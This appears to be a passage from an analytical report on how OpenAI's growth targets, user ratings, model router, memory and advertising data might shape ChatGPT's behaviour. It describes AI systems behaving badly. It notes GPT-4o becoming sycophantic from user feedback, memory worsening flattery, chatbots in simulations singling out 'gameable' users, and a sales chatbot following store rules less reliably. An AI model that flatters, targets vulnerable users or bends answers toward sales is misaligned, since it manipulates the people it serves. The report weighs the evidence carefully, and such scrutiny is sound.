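A growth target gives staff a reason to favour whichever candidate model brings more people back, and the memo reportedly came after a safer model had proved less popular. But the target was not itself a training reward, and OpenAI could have met it by adding features, making ChatGPT faster or advertising it. In December Altman declared a "code red" and, according to Schechner and colleagues, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters describe this as a call to rely more on the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, though Altman believed the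 company had dealt with its worst effects.

An earlier episode also suggests that evidence about heavy users was slow to affect the product. OpenAI and researchers at MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may have used it more. The researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI introduced break reminders months later, in August 2025.

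### Ratings, retention and memory since then

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to judge whether ChatGPT helps people over time, instead of relying only on their first reaction to an answer. It did not describe the new method or say how much weight it gives thumbs ratings. Meta has been more specific about its AI characters. Nie and colleagues explained that it kept users' thumbs-ups out of the characters' main training reward.

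OpenAI trains at least one part of ChatGPT on user behaviour. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals including how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. The router could learn to send people to whichever model they find more agreeable, though it can't make either model write more flattering answers.

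OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A chatbot that solves a problem quickly may reduce time spent but increase return visits. However, a user who depends on the chatbot for reassurance may also make many short visits.

Some later changes seem to go against maximising engagement. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some people were strongly attached to it. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate.

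GPT-5.5 Instant also draws on more information about each user. Memory lets a chatbot tailor its answers to what someone needs, but OpenAI had found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases. Memory can also supply the kind of cue that chatbots used to identify gameable users in simulations by Williams and colleagues. Memory alone does not reward a model for treating those users differently, because their reactions would also have to influence training or the choice of model.

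### What advertising data returns

ChatGPT began testing ads in the US in February 2026, which gave OpenAI a new source of outcome feedback. The process has four main steps:

1. OpenAI's system matches ads to the topic of a conversation. As OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, it may also use past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads.
2. The user sees a labelled ad, separate from the chatbot's answer, and may click on it.
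3. If the user then buys something, signs up or becomes a sales lead, the advertiser can report this to OpenAI. It does so through a piece of code on its website, called a pixel, or directly from its own computers.
4. The advertiser receives aggregated results. OpenAI also uses the reports to improve how it matches and delivers ads, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In most campaigns, advertisers paid per click or had the system optimise for outcomes such as purchases (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

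Advertisers learn much less from this than OpenAI could. The system matches ads to conversations using search queries that it writes itself and that advertisers can't see. OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). A furniture shop might therefore learn that its ad was followed by 40 sofa sales, but not what the buyers had been discussing with ChatGPT. OpenAI has the conversations and receives reports of the sales.

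A recorded sale does not show that an ad persuaded anyone. OpenAI gives the example of an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads, but some of those customers might have bought anyway. To find out, the shop would need a control group that did not see the ad. Some of OpenAI's outside measurement partners offer such tests, according to OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations*.

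The reports can also miss sales. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* that when OpenAI began showing advertisers purchases by people who had seen an ad without clicking, it counted only purchases made within one day and did not use them in bidding or billing. But AdExchanger cites an analysis in which ordinary ChatGPT conversations led people to visit a brand's website weeks or months later.

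### Whether ads affect the assistant

All of this feedback concerns which ads people see. Training ChatGPT on it would be a separate step, rewarding the assistant when its answers led to a sale. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and none of the public evidence described here shows that it has broken this promise.

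Outsiders could partly check it by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. If the answers favoured advertisers only on the accounts with ads, that would suggest the ads were directly influencing the answers. But the comparison would miss any change OpenAI had made to the model for everyone.

Ads could still affect the assistant by influencing which model OpenAI releases. If a candidate model increased daily use by 1% and the number of ads rose in proportion, it would bring in about $10 million more a year at the August rate. Ads could have this effect even if OpenAI never showed the model any sales data. OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent would not prevent it, because the pledge does not cover return visits.

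Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads in February 2026, raised a similar concern in a *New York Times* essay. As quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she argued that the company probably already increases daily use by making the model more flattering. She relied on press reports about OpenAI's focus on daily users, so her argument is not separate evidence that the company trains its models this way.

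Ads and chatbot answers may become harder to tell apart. When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it suggested that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. A chatbot that answered those questions would be selling a product while reading each customer's replies. If OpenAI or the advertiser then trained it on which conversations ended in a purchase, it would resemble Javo, the sales chatbot that followed store policies less reliably when its developer left out separate training on rules.
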